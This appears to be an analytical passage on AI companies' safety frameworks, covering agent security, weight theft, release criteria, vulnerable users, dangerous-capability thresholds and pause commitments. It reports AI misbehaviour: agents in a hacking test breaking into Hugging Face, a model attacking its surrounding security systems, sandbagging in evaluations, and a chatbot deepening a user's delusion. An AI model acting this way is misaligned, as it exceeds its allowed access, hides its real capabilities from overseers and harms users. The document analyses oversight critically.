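By the time of its 2026 Transparency Report, Microsoft had added threat modelling techniques for agents to the SDL and the Responsible AI Standard. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these techniques. Over 30 percent of the Sensitive Use cases the company reviewed that year involved agents.

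The report also describes tools for applying these ideas. A verifiable identity for each agent lets administrators trace its actions and revoke its access. Separate policies set which tools an agent may use and when a person must approve an action. Microsoft defends against prompt injection with classifiers that look for attacks and with spotlighting, a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text.

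Microsoft and Google therefore give similar advice about permissions, human approval and logging. They differ on safe shutdown, for which Google's SAIF has no separate control. If an administrator halts an agent while it is moving customer records, half of them might be in the old system and half in the new, so the team needs to plan for interruptions.

The SDL also has more force than SAIF, because Microsoft imposes it on its own engineers. But outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the new rules are, because in its February announcement Microsoft named the six areas and promised practical guidance in the following months without setting out the requirements. Microsoft argued that requirements for AI must be flexible, because AI systems behave less predictably than other software. That is probably true, but flexible requirements are harder for auditors to check.

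### Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights can do more lasting damage than tricking the model once. The thief can run the copy without the developer's safeguards and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Google says the size of a generative model is not a major obstacle to stealing it, and gives the example of Meta's Llama model, which leaked online and so bypassed Meta's process for approving users.

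SAIF treats theft mainly as a threat to intellectual property, security and privacy. It offers the same controls for a model that sorts photos as for one that could help design a weapon. Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, call for stronger protection as a model becomes more dangerous.

Many people describe that protection with five security levels from RAND, a US research institute, which published them in 2024. RAND defined each level by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

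1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
5. the top-priority operations of those same organisations

Defining security levels by the attackers they must stop is useful because a developer then has to improve its defences as attackers improve. But a company cannot easily prove that it has reached a level. A lack of known thefts might mean that its security is good, that no serious attacker has tried, or that it has not noticed a theft.

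### What the frontier frameworks promise

In December 2025 METR found that 11 of the 12 published frontier safety policies covered the security of model weights. Only the policy of Naver, a South Korean company, did not. But the commitments differed greatly. Meta, for instance, limited its protection for the most dangerous models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have revised their frameworks since METR's review, and Anthropic's revision changed how firmly it commits to some security measures.

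Google bases its security levels on RAND's approach. Version 3.0 of its framework recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation, and level 3 for models that had substantially sped up AI research. In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the recommendation for three types of dangerous AI to "level 2+", as Rijo reported.

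Under the old recommendation of level 2 security, as RAND defines it, a criminal syndicate could still steal a model and might sell it to someone who wanted a weapon. Level 2+ should reduce that risk, although the name suggests that it is still short of level 3.

Microsoft appears to promise stronger security for comparably dangerous models. Its "high" risk level includes models that give someone with a scientific education meaningful help in making a known weapon. Microsoft promises to secure models at this level against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's level 3. Microsoft reports that its early-2026 revision did not change operational policy. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so the same model might not reach both.

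OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists security practices rather than the types of attacker they should stop. It requires six kinds of measure for models with "high" capability, including limits on access, several layers of defence, and audits. An auditor could check that each measure exists, but could not tell from the list whether the measures would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

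For models at the more dangerous "critical" level, OpenAI also requires security controls during development. In April 2025 it said it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It was still applying the April 2025 version in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. Those abilities were not confirmed, but the case was close enough to make the missing update a concern.

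Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Under its 2025 policy, once a model crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. Anthropic also expected independent experts to test its defences.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. GovAI gives RAND-level security as an example. Anthropic argues that if it met these commitments and others did not, it might fall behind less careful companies, which would be bad for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the structure of version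 3.0, beginning with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap and rules for publishing and externally reviewing risk reports.

Google made a similar argument about its highest security level, level 4. It recommended this level for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, but added that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it.

The argument has some merit. Strong security is expensive and slows research, and if five companies have equally capable models, a thief can choose the one with the weakest protection. One company's extra spending would then prevent little harm. But the argument is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief could not get an equally capable model from a less careful rival.

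## Safety in everyday use: reliability, failures and vulnerable users

Even perfect security would not stop an AI product from making harmful mistakes. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard deals with such mistakes mainly through four goals, which apply to all of the company's AI systems. Microsoft labels them A3 (A for accountability) and RS1 to RS3 (RS for reliability and safety):

- A3: the system solves the problem it is for.
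- RS1: the team knows in which conditions the system works safely, and how often it may fail in them.
- RS2: the team can fix failures or work around them quickly.
- RS3: the team keeps monitoring and testing the system after release.

### Responsible Release Criteria

A3 and RS1 both depend on Responsible Release Criteria. Each criterion sets a limit for something the team can measure, such as "no more than 3 wrong words in 100". The team writes down the criteria, plans how to test them, and records the results before release.

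A3 requires criteria for types of error as well as for overall performance. Writing "a" instead of "the" and "fifty" instead of "fifteen" in a medical note are both one-word errors, but the second could lead to an overdose. Teams must also analyse how well a model's inputs and outputs represent the things they stand for. If a tool judged drivers' tiredness from their blinking, its team would have to document when blinking is a poor sign of tiredness, for example in people with dry eyes.

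Under RS1, the team also identifies the conditions of use that affect reliability, such as background noise, and sets an acceptable range for each. It then sets an acceptable error rate within those ranges and decides whether some uses need stricter limits.

### A medical transcription tool

Suppose a team builds a tool that transcribes doctors' dictation in consulting rooms and emergency departments. The team decides that the tool should work with background noise of up to 75 decibels, and sets two limits. The numbers are invented.

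| Type of error | Limit | Consulting room, 50 decibels | Emergency department, 70 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Wrong drug names or doses | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 12 in 1,000 |

The tool passes in the consulting room but fails badly in the emergency department. If doctors there dictated 400 drug names and doses a day, it would get about five wrong.

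Under RS1 the team must first try to fix the problem, perhaps by training the model on noisier recordings. If the tool still does not meet its limits, the team must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. The team would probably lower the noise limit to 55 decibels and list emergency departments as an unsupported use. Customers must receive the test results and the list of unsupported uses.

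A doctor could still carry the tool into the emergency department. RS1 does not require the team to make the tool measure the noise and switch itself off.

RS2 covers the mistakes the system still makes, even in quiet rooms. The team must list predictable failures and whom they could hurt, and design the system to prevent those failures where it can. For example, it might require the doctor to confirm every dose before saving a note. Where the team cannot prevent a failure, it must build a fallback, such as sending the recording to a human typist, and estimate how long the switch takes.

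The team also needs a plan for failures that nobody foresaw. The plan must state how long it would take to return every hospital to an earlier version, and how long to turn off a single feature. The Standard sets no maximum for either, so a team could write "four hours" or "four days" and comply. Writing down the times is still useful, because the team may discover before an emergency that it has no quick way to turn the tool off.

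RS3 requires the team to repeat its tests and monitor the system after release. The team must also give customers a way to report failures and the public a way to send feedback, so a patient who finds a wrong dose in their record should be able to report it. If the team learns that emergency doctors are using the tool anyway, it must either test and support that use or tell customers that the use is unsupported.

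### Who chooses the limits

The Standard lets each team set its own acceptable error rates, which makes sense for a company with thousands of products. But the team in the example could have allowed 15 wrong doses in 1,000, and the emergency department would then have passed. Reviewers might have objected, but the Standard has no limit they could have cited.

Seeing the test results gives customers some protection. A hospital, for example, can decide that a rate of 12 in 1,000 is too high, whatever limit the team set.

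Microsoft's own case studies show how its teams test products but give little idea of how strict their limits are. Copilot Health, for example, answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. According to Microsoft, the team worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot in someone with calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected American adults. The case study does not give the error rate the team was prepared to accept or how often the clinicians found a dangerous answer.

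Teams cannot set every safety limit at zero, because stricter filters also block harmless content. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, it found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, whom the user had not asked for. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures, because the possible harm to children was so serious.

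### Emotional dependence, self-harm and children

The four goals suit tools with a specific task, such as transcription, but many people now bring personal troubles to chatbots. In a project on teenagers' use of AI, Microsoft (2026) found that 59 percent of participants thought someone their age might open up to AI because it does not judge them. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots (cited in Virginia Division of Legislative Services, *Supplementary Report*, 2026).

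Microsoft's redesigned Standard includes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers users and adapts to them from one session to the next. Teams must use techniques that prevent the AI from behaving like a person, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. The policy also includes stronger safeguards for young users.

Microsoft's report describes the policy only briefly and does not explain how to distinguish friendliness from entanglement. If a chatbot greets lonely users with "I'm glad you came back", for instance, some would take this as ordinary politeness, but others might feel that someone was waiting for them.

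Microsoft is more specific about Copilot, its consumer chatbot. According to *Safe Participation Framework* (Jackson and Benn, 2026), everyone must now sign in, and children under 13 may not use it. Copilot reminds users to take breaks and directs them to crisis support when it detects a risk of self-harm. It also has guardrails against "delusional outputs", which could mean answers that feed a user's delusions or answers the model has made up.

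Microsoft tells young people on its advice page that AI is "a tool, not a friend". It does not personalise Copilot's answers to them from past conversations, which should make the chatbot feel less like a companion who knows them. Parents can block Copilot, limit its hours or choose which features their child may use. Microsoft's examples of these features include AI companions, which fits awkwardly with its advice that AI is not a friend.

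OpenAI sets its rules for ChatGPT in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and should encourage relationships offline. It should take extra care with subjects such as suicide, romantic roleplay and eating disorders, and when a teenager asks it to keep dangerous behaviour secret.

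OpenAI was also introducing a system that predicts whether a user is a minor. If the company is unsure, it applies its rules for teenagers and lets adults prove their age. This will annoy some adults, but it is safer because teenagers who lie about their age may still get the protections.

OpenAI describes its principles for teenage users as "intended model behavior", and a model can fall short of them. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as one area where its safeguards needed strengthening.

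OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the company's standard safety tests. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and checks whether the model's answers break OpenAI's policies. Because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The failure rate in real conversations is probably much lower.

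Even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15 percent showed signs of emotional dependence. It called these estimates rough. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1 in 100 of the people with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 5,600 people a week.

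Google leaves everyday harms like these to practices under its AI Principles, and Anthropic mainly to its Usage Policy. The American television station KVIA noted a series of press reports in 2025 that raised concerns about Meta's chatbot and AI characters having sexual conversations with accounts whose users identified themselves as minors. In the same period, Microsoft ruled out erotica in Copilot.

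### When a working chatbot deepens a delusion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him messages through his radio, and asks for help recording when the messages arrive. The chatbot makes a table, remembers it the next day and helps him look for patterns. After three weeks he has 200 entries and is more convinced than ever that the messages are real. The chatbot has followed his instructions and added no false facts. He has never mentioned hurting himself or anyone else.

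On a narrow reading of the 2022 Standard, every reply would pass if the team defined the chatbot's purpose as helping with everyday tasks and counted only wrong facts and ignored instructions as errors.

But the team could have defined safety more broadly. RS1 requires it to write down what "reliable and safe behavior" means for its system, and that definition could include not reinforcing a user's delusions. RS2 requires it to list predictable failures, and reinforcing delusions is now easy to predict. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) warned that chatbots were not designed for emotional support and have been known to reinforce delusional behaviour. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* described a test in which a character spoke of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. ChatGPT did not challenge the idea at first, and suggested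 emergency services only after the scenario escalated.

Under RS3, the team could catch the problem after release if it treated emotional support as a new use. It would then have to test the chatbot for that use or declare it unsupported. A line in the documentation would do very little for a man alone at night with his radio, though it might protect a hospital deciding whether to buy a transcription tool.

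The 2022 text therefore allows a team to count the case as a failure but does not clearly require it to. This matters because Microsoft's frontier framework would not cover the case either. Microsoft uses its broader AI governance, which includes the Standard, for risks that do not threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

The Sensitive Interactions Policy should help close the gap. Microsoft's 2026 report also lists "psychosocial" risks separately from poor reliability or accuracy, which it calls "product malfunction". This distinction seems right because it lets the company treat the man's worsening delusion as a safety problem without having to find a wrong answer in the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec leads to a similar result because it forbids encouraging delusions, as CDO Magazine reported, though someone would still have to decide whether making the table counts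 as encouragement.

The case is also hard to test for, because each reply looks helpful on its own and the danger appears only over the three weeks. OpenAI is working on risks that become clear over time, which it calls a "difficult, long-term challenge". It says this work has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others, but the man has shown no sign of either.

A team could apply release criteria to whole conversations instead. It might simulate 1,000 long exchanges with users who have delusions, and limit how many may end with the chatbot still supporting the delusion. If the limit were strict, the chatbot might start questioning the sanity of a novelist whose character hears messages on the radio. The test would also measure only the chatbot's replies, so the team would need to follow real users to find out whether their delusions had deepened.

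## Safety from severe harm: thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, so that the company acts before the harm happens. They do this because a company could not stop an epidemic that someone had already started with its model's help, whereas it can still change a chatbot after learning that the chatbot has deepened people's delusions.

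Companies set a very high bar for severe harm. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gave similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Anthropic's current definition refers to existential and global threats and gives no figures. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the 2023 definition but might not meet the current one.

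### From a risk to a decision on release

Most of the frameworks follow roughly the same six steps:

1. The company chooses a risk. OpenAI tracks a risk if there is a plausible path to severe harm, if it can measure the abilities involved, if people could not do the same thing with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to reverse.
2. It describes how the harm would come about. This description, called a threat model, covers who might attack, what they cannot do now and how a model might help them.
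3. It sets a capability threshold. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause the harm.
4. It tests the model, usually before release and sometimes during training.
5. It matches the safeguards to the results.
6. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or to go on developing it.

The choice of risks matters because companies set thresholds only for the risks they list. OpenAI, for example, treats nuclear weapons as a subject for further research, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon include them among the risks they test for.

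Testing is the hardest step to get right, because a model may do worse in a test than it would for a determined user. In December 2025 METR found that seven of the 12 published frameworks included a plan to draw out a model's full abilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

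For these reasons, a low score does not prove that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. But it added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### A biological weapons threshold at two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background. It reaches OpenAI's equivalent, called "high" capability, if it can meaningfully help novices with a similar background, compared with the tools available in 2021.

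The fixed date matters because small increases can add up across models. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 in 100 novices could have completed a dangerous project in 2021. One company's model raises that to 5, a rival's model to 8, and the first company's next model to 11. Each increase of 3 might look negligible, but the last model makes success more than five times as likely as it was in 2021.

A model that crosses the lower threshold can still go on sale. OpenAI requires stronger security for such a model, and safeguards against misuse before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "high" for biological and chemical risk and released them in July with safeguards.

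Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. It also watches for new attacks and rewards people who report ways around the filters. Trusted users can get exemptions, which might matter to a vaccine laboratory whose ordinary questions trigger a filter. Anthropic expects these measures to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more dangerous, but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

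The higher thresholds concern expertise that very few people have. Anthropic's applies to a model that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and use a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI's "critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that could carry out the whole process without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment.

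Here OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. Anthropic instead plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, a developer should show that even a well-funded group could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably require security at about RAND's level 4.

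On paper, then, if both companies had the same model, OpenAI might have to stop work while Anthropic only had to widen its filters. Readers cannot tell from the texts whose safeguards would hold up better in practice. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a comparison of developers' safeguards in July 2026.

### Seven frameworks compared

The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their current frameworks, and the others are based on METR's December 2025 comparison. Google and Microsoft have since revised their frameworks, although Microsoft reports that its revision did not change its operational policy.

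| Company | Risks covered | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that sabotages the organisations relying on it; automated research | Any of four thresholds described in words | Its own planned safeguards, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" or "critical" capability | Stronger security at "high", with misuse safeguards before release for weapons and cyberattacks; a halt to development at "critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
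| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | A rating of low, medium, high or critical | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development |
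| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | A model that would "uniquely enable" a listed attack | A stop to development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Mainly scores on benchmarks | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release |

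The word "critical" means different things in these documents. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve it for their highest level. Google uses it even for its first level of help with weapons, which concerns attackers with low to medium resources and so is closer to OpenAI's "high".

METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon and xAI. A company that promises only to delay release can keep training a dangerous model and using it internally. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause damage during a test.

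Anthropic's current policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for radiological or nuclear weapons. METR had listed all three among the risks that the 2025 version covered. Anthropic can still discuss dangers that have no threshold in its regular risk reports.

xAI relies more on numbers than most companies do. A score is easier for an outsider to check than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". But a model might stay under the limit on a set of exam questions and still be useful to someone in a laboratory. xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them.

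### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Most of these lists include AI research because a model that speeds it up could bring every other threshold closer. OpenAI places a model at the critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

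Anthropic's threshold also has two parts. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. By doubling, Anthropic means two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and more efficient methods together normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

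In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second part. It does not count as crossed while overall progress stays constant or slows, for example because chips are scarce, even if AI tools are speeding up research enormously. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway progress, and that steady progress gives less reason to expect it. This is consistent, but Anthropic could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing this part of the threshold. If a chip shortage then ended, progress might speed up very quickly.

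### Clauses about rivals

Several companies' frameworks let them do less on safety if their competitors do less. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes one such clause, which OpenAI included in 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, as long as this does not raise the overall level of risk. That condition would be difficult to check, because OpenAI would have to estimate how much danger the rival's model had already created and how much its own model would add.

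Anthropic approaches the problem from the other side and names two situations in which it will delay its work if necessary:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
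- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These clauses leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals reached the threshold at about the same time and one rival was careless, neither clause would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all of its rivals would be careful. Companies also keep their strongest unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about them may be rare. Since both clauses depend on the threshold for AI research, a model whose only dangerous capability was helping to design a new pathogen would not trigger either.

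If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals are no safer, it must explain the comparison publicly and get its board's approval. It must also acknowledge any significant risk from its own models, even if they add little to existing risk.

Meta's definition of the threshold has a similar loophole. If a rival's model already makes an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model does not "uniquely" enable that attack. OpenAI uses 2021 as its point of comparison, so the rival's model would not affect whether a threshold had been crossed. Google made its highest level of security depend on adoption by the whole field, but it too measures help with weapons against a world without generative AI.

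### The promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic still publicly promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

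The rewrite of 24 February 2026 ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its two clauses do not cover. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

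Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a review for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but Anthropic's texts clearly support their conclusion about that company. The case against OpenAI is less simple, because its 2025 framework contains both the clause about rivals and a plain instruction to halt at the critical level.

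Anthropic's main reason is that a careful company that holds back may fall behind careless ones. It gives the same reason for no longer promising to adopt the strictest security on its own. A pause by Anthropic alone might then not reduce risk, because the public faces the combined risk from all companies' models and the old commitment covered only Anthropic's.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic concedes that the situation in question "has not yet arisen". It gave up the firm promise in advance because it thought the situation likely. A narrower exception could have kept the duty to pause until a less careful rival had actually caught up. The current text also weakens the pressure on those rivals, since each company can now use the others to justify its own conduct.

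The other reason is that companies set the early thresholds and tests before the science could support them. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company later found that it could not measure this margin with confidence. The policy also required new tests every three months, which left Anthropic's teams too little time to improve them. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

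Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Two of these are that severe misalignment throughout a model, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. These claims are far more informative than a checklist of controls, but they are harder to assess, because readers can easily spot a missing control but may disagree about whether "somewhat likely" is good enough.

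*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, suggests that outsiders misread the company's old promise. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had left itself no way to back out. But if the commitment was always so conditional, the field's best-known promise to stop was weaker than it looked, and rewriting the policy mainly made this visible.

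### OpenAI and the critical threshold for cyberattacks

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule about halting after an incident that began with a different model. AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents' model was also unreleased.

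On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model's cyber capabilities are critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if, when given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded the automatic monitoring of its models, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should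 pause the activity.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking skills. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August. Twenty-five days had passed since the first announcement.

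Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It could reply that it had new requirements in place by the time it concluded that Astra was critical. But the rule has no exception for small experiments, and OpenAI knew from 7 August that the model might be critical. Halting development as soon as it could not rule out a critical capability would have been safer and easier to check.

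The framework still lacked a critical standard, so OpenAI also had to decide what safeguards Astra needed while delaying a valuable product. Companies set thresholds in advance partly to avoid making such decisions under commercial pressure.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. Astra still failed to refuse about 1 request in 12, though separate filters and account monitoring might catch some of those.

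OpenAI's framework allows release when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it still relied on its own judgement of several kinds of evidence in its decision on Astra.

Another test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around an incident it already understood. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

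The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a weakness in frameworks that concentrate on release, because the harm happened during a test, before any customer had the model. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools.

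OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to bring these safeguards together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### Anthropic's pause on releases

Anthropic's looser policy was also tested that month. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said on 19 November that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. This criticism suggests that the activation may have concerned the policy's threshold for AI research, which has the most demanding consequences. If a model has crossed that threshold, Anthropic must get an outside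 review of any risk report on the model whose public version omits important information.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his thinking the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that halting AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argued that companies needed to slow down and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

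The pause is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding promise, because the company gave up sales when a strict reading of its policy may not have required it to. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed condition for judging that decision.

Pausing a model's general release also leaves some of the risk in place. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by an AI system is most likely to matter in the near term inside the major AI companies, where models help train their successors and produce the evidence about their safety. Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it through Anthropic's products, but it does not reduce the risk of sabotage if the company's own researchers keep using it.

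## Fairness: what the frameworks require and what they leave out

Among the large developers' documents, Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard has the most detailed rules on fairness. It has three fairness goals:

- F1, quality of service: the system works about equally well for different demographic groups.
- F2, allocation: the system keeps differences small in who gets loans, jobs, housing and other essentials.
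- F3, representation: the system avoids stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups of people.

A bank might buy software that transcribes customers' calls (covered by F1), a tool that scores loan applications (F2) and an image generator for its adverts (F3).

### F1: similar quality of service

F1 applies where groups might get different quality of service and Microsoft could remedy this by building the system differently. Under the nine requirements in Microsoft's text, the team must:

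- F1.1: list the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women with a regional accent
- F1.2: check whether its data includes enough of these people, and collect more if not
- F1.3: choose what to measure, on which parts of the system and with which test data
- F1.4: set a maximum gap between groups for each measure, and "any" minimum level that every group should reach
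- F1.5: test the system against these targets
- F1.6: rethink the design to raise poor results and shrink the gaps
- F1.7: record any "justifiable factors" behind the shortfalls that remain
- F1.8: record the results and decide how often to repeat the tests
- F1.9: tell customers which groups may get worse service, and why

The core of this is measuring performance separately for each group, which Microsoft calls a disaggregated evaluation in its 2022 reference guide to the Standard. Many of the Standard's requirements came from a fairness checklist that researchers designed with people who build AI.

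A team that set only a maximum gap could comply by making the tool worse for the people it served best, while setting only a minimum level would let it improve the tool for most users every year and leave one group at that minimum. But the word "any" seems to make the minimum optional, so a team might set only the maximum gap.

The team may state the gap between groups in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can decide whether a product passes. If a tool gets 0.5 percent of words wrong for one group and 2 percent for another, the absolute gap is 1.5 percentage points, but the second group's error rate is four times as high.

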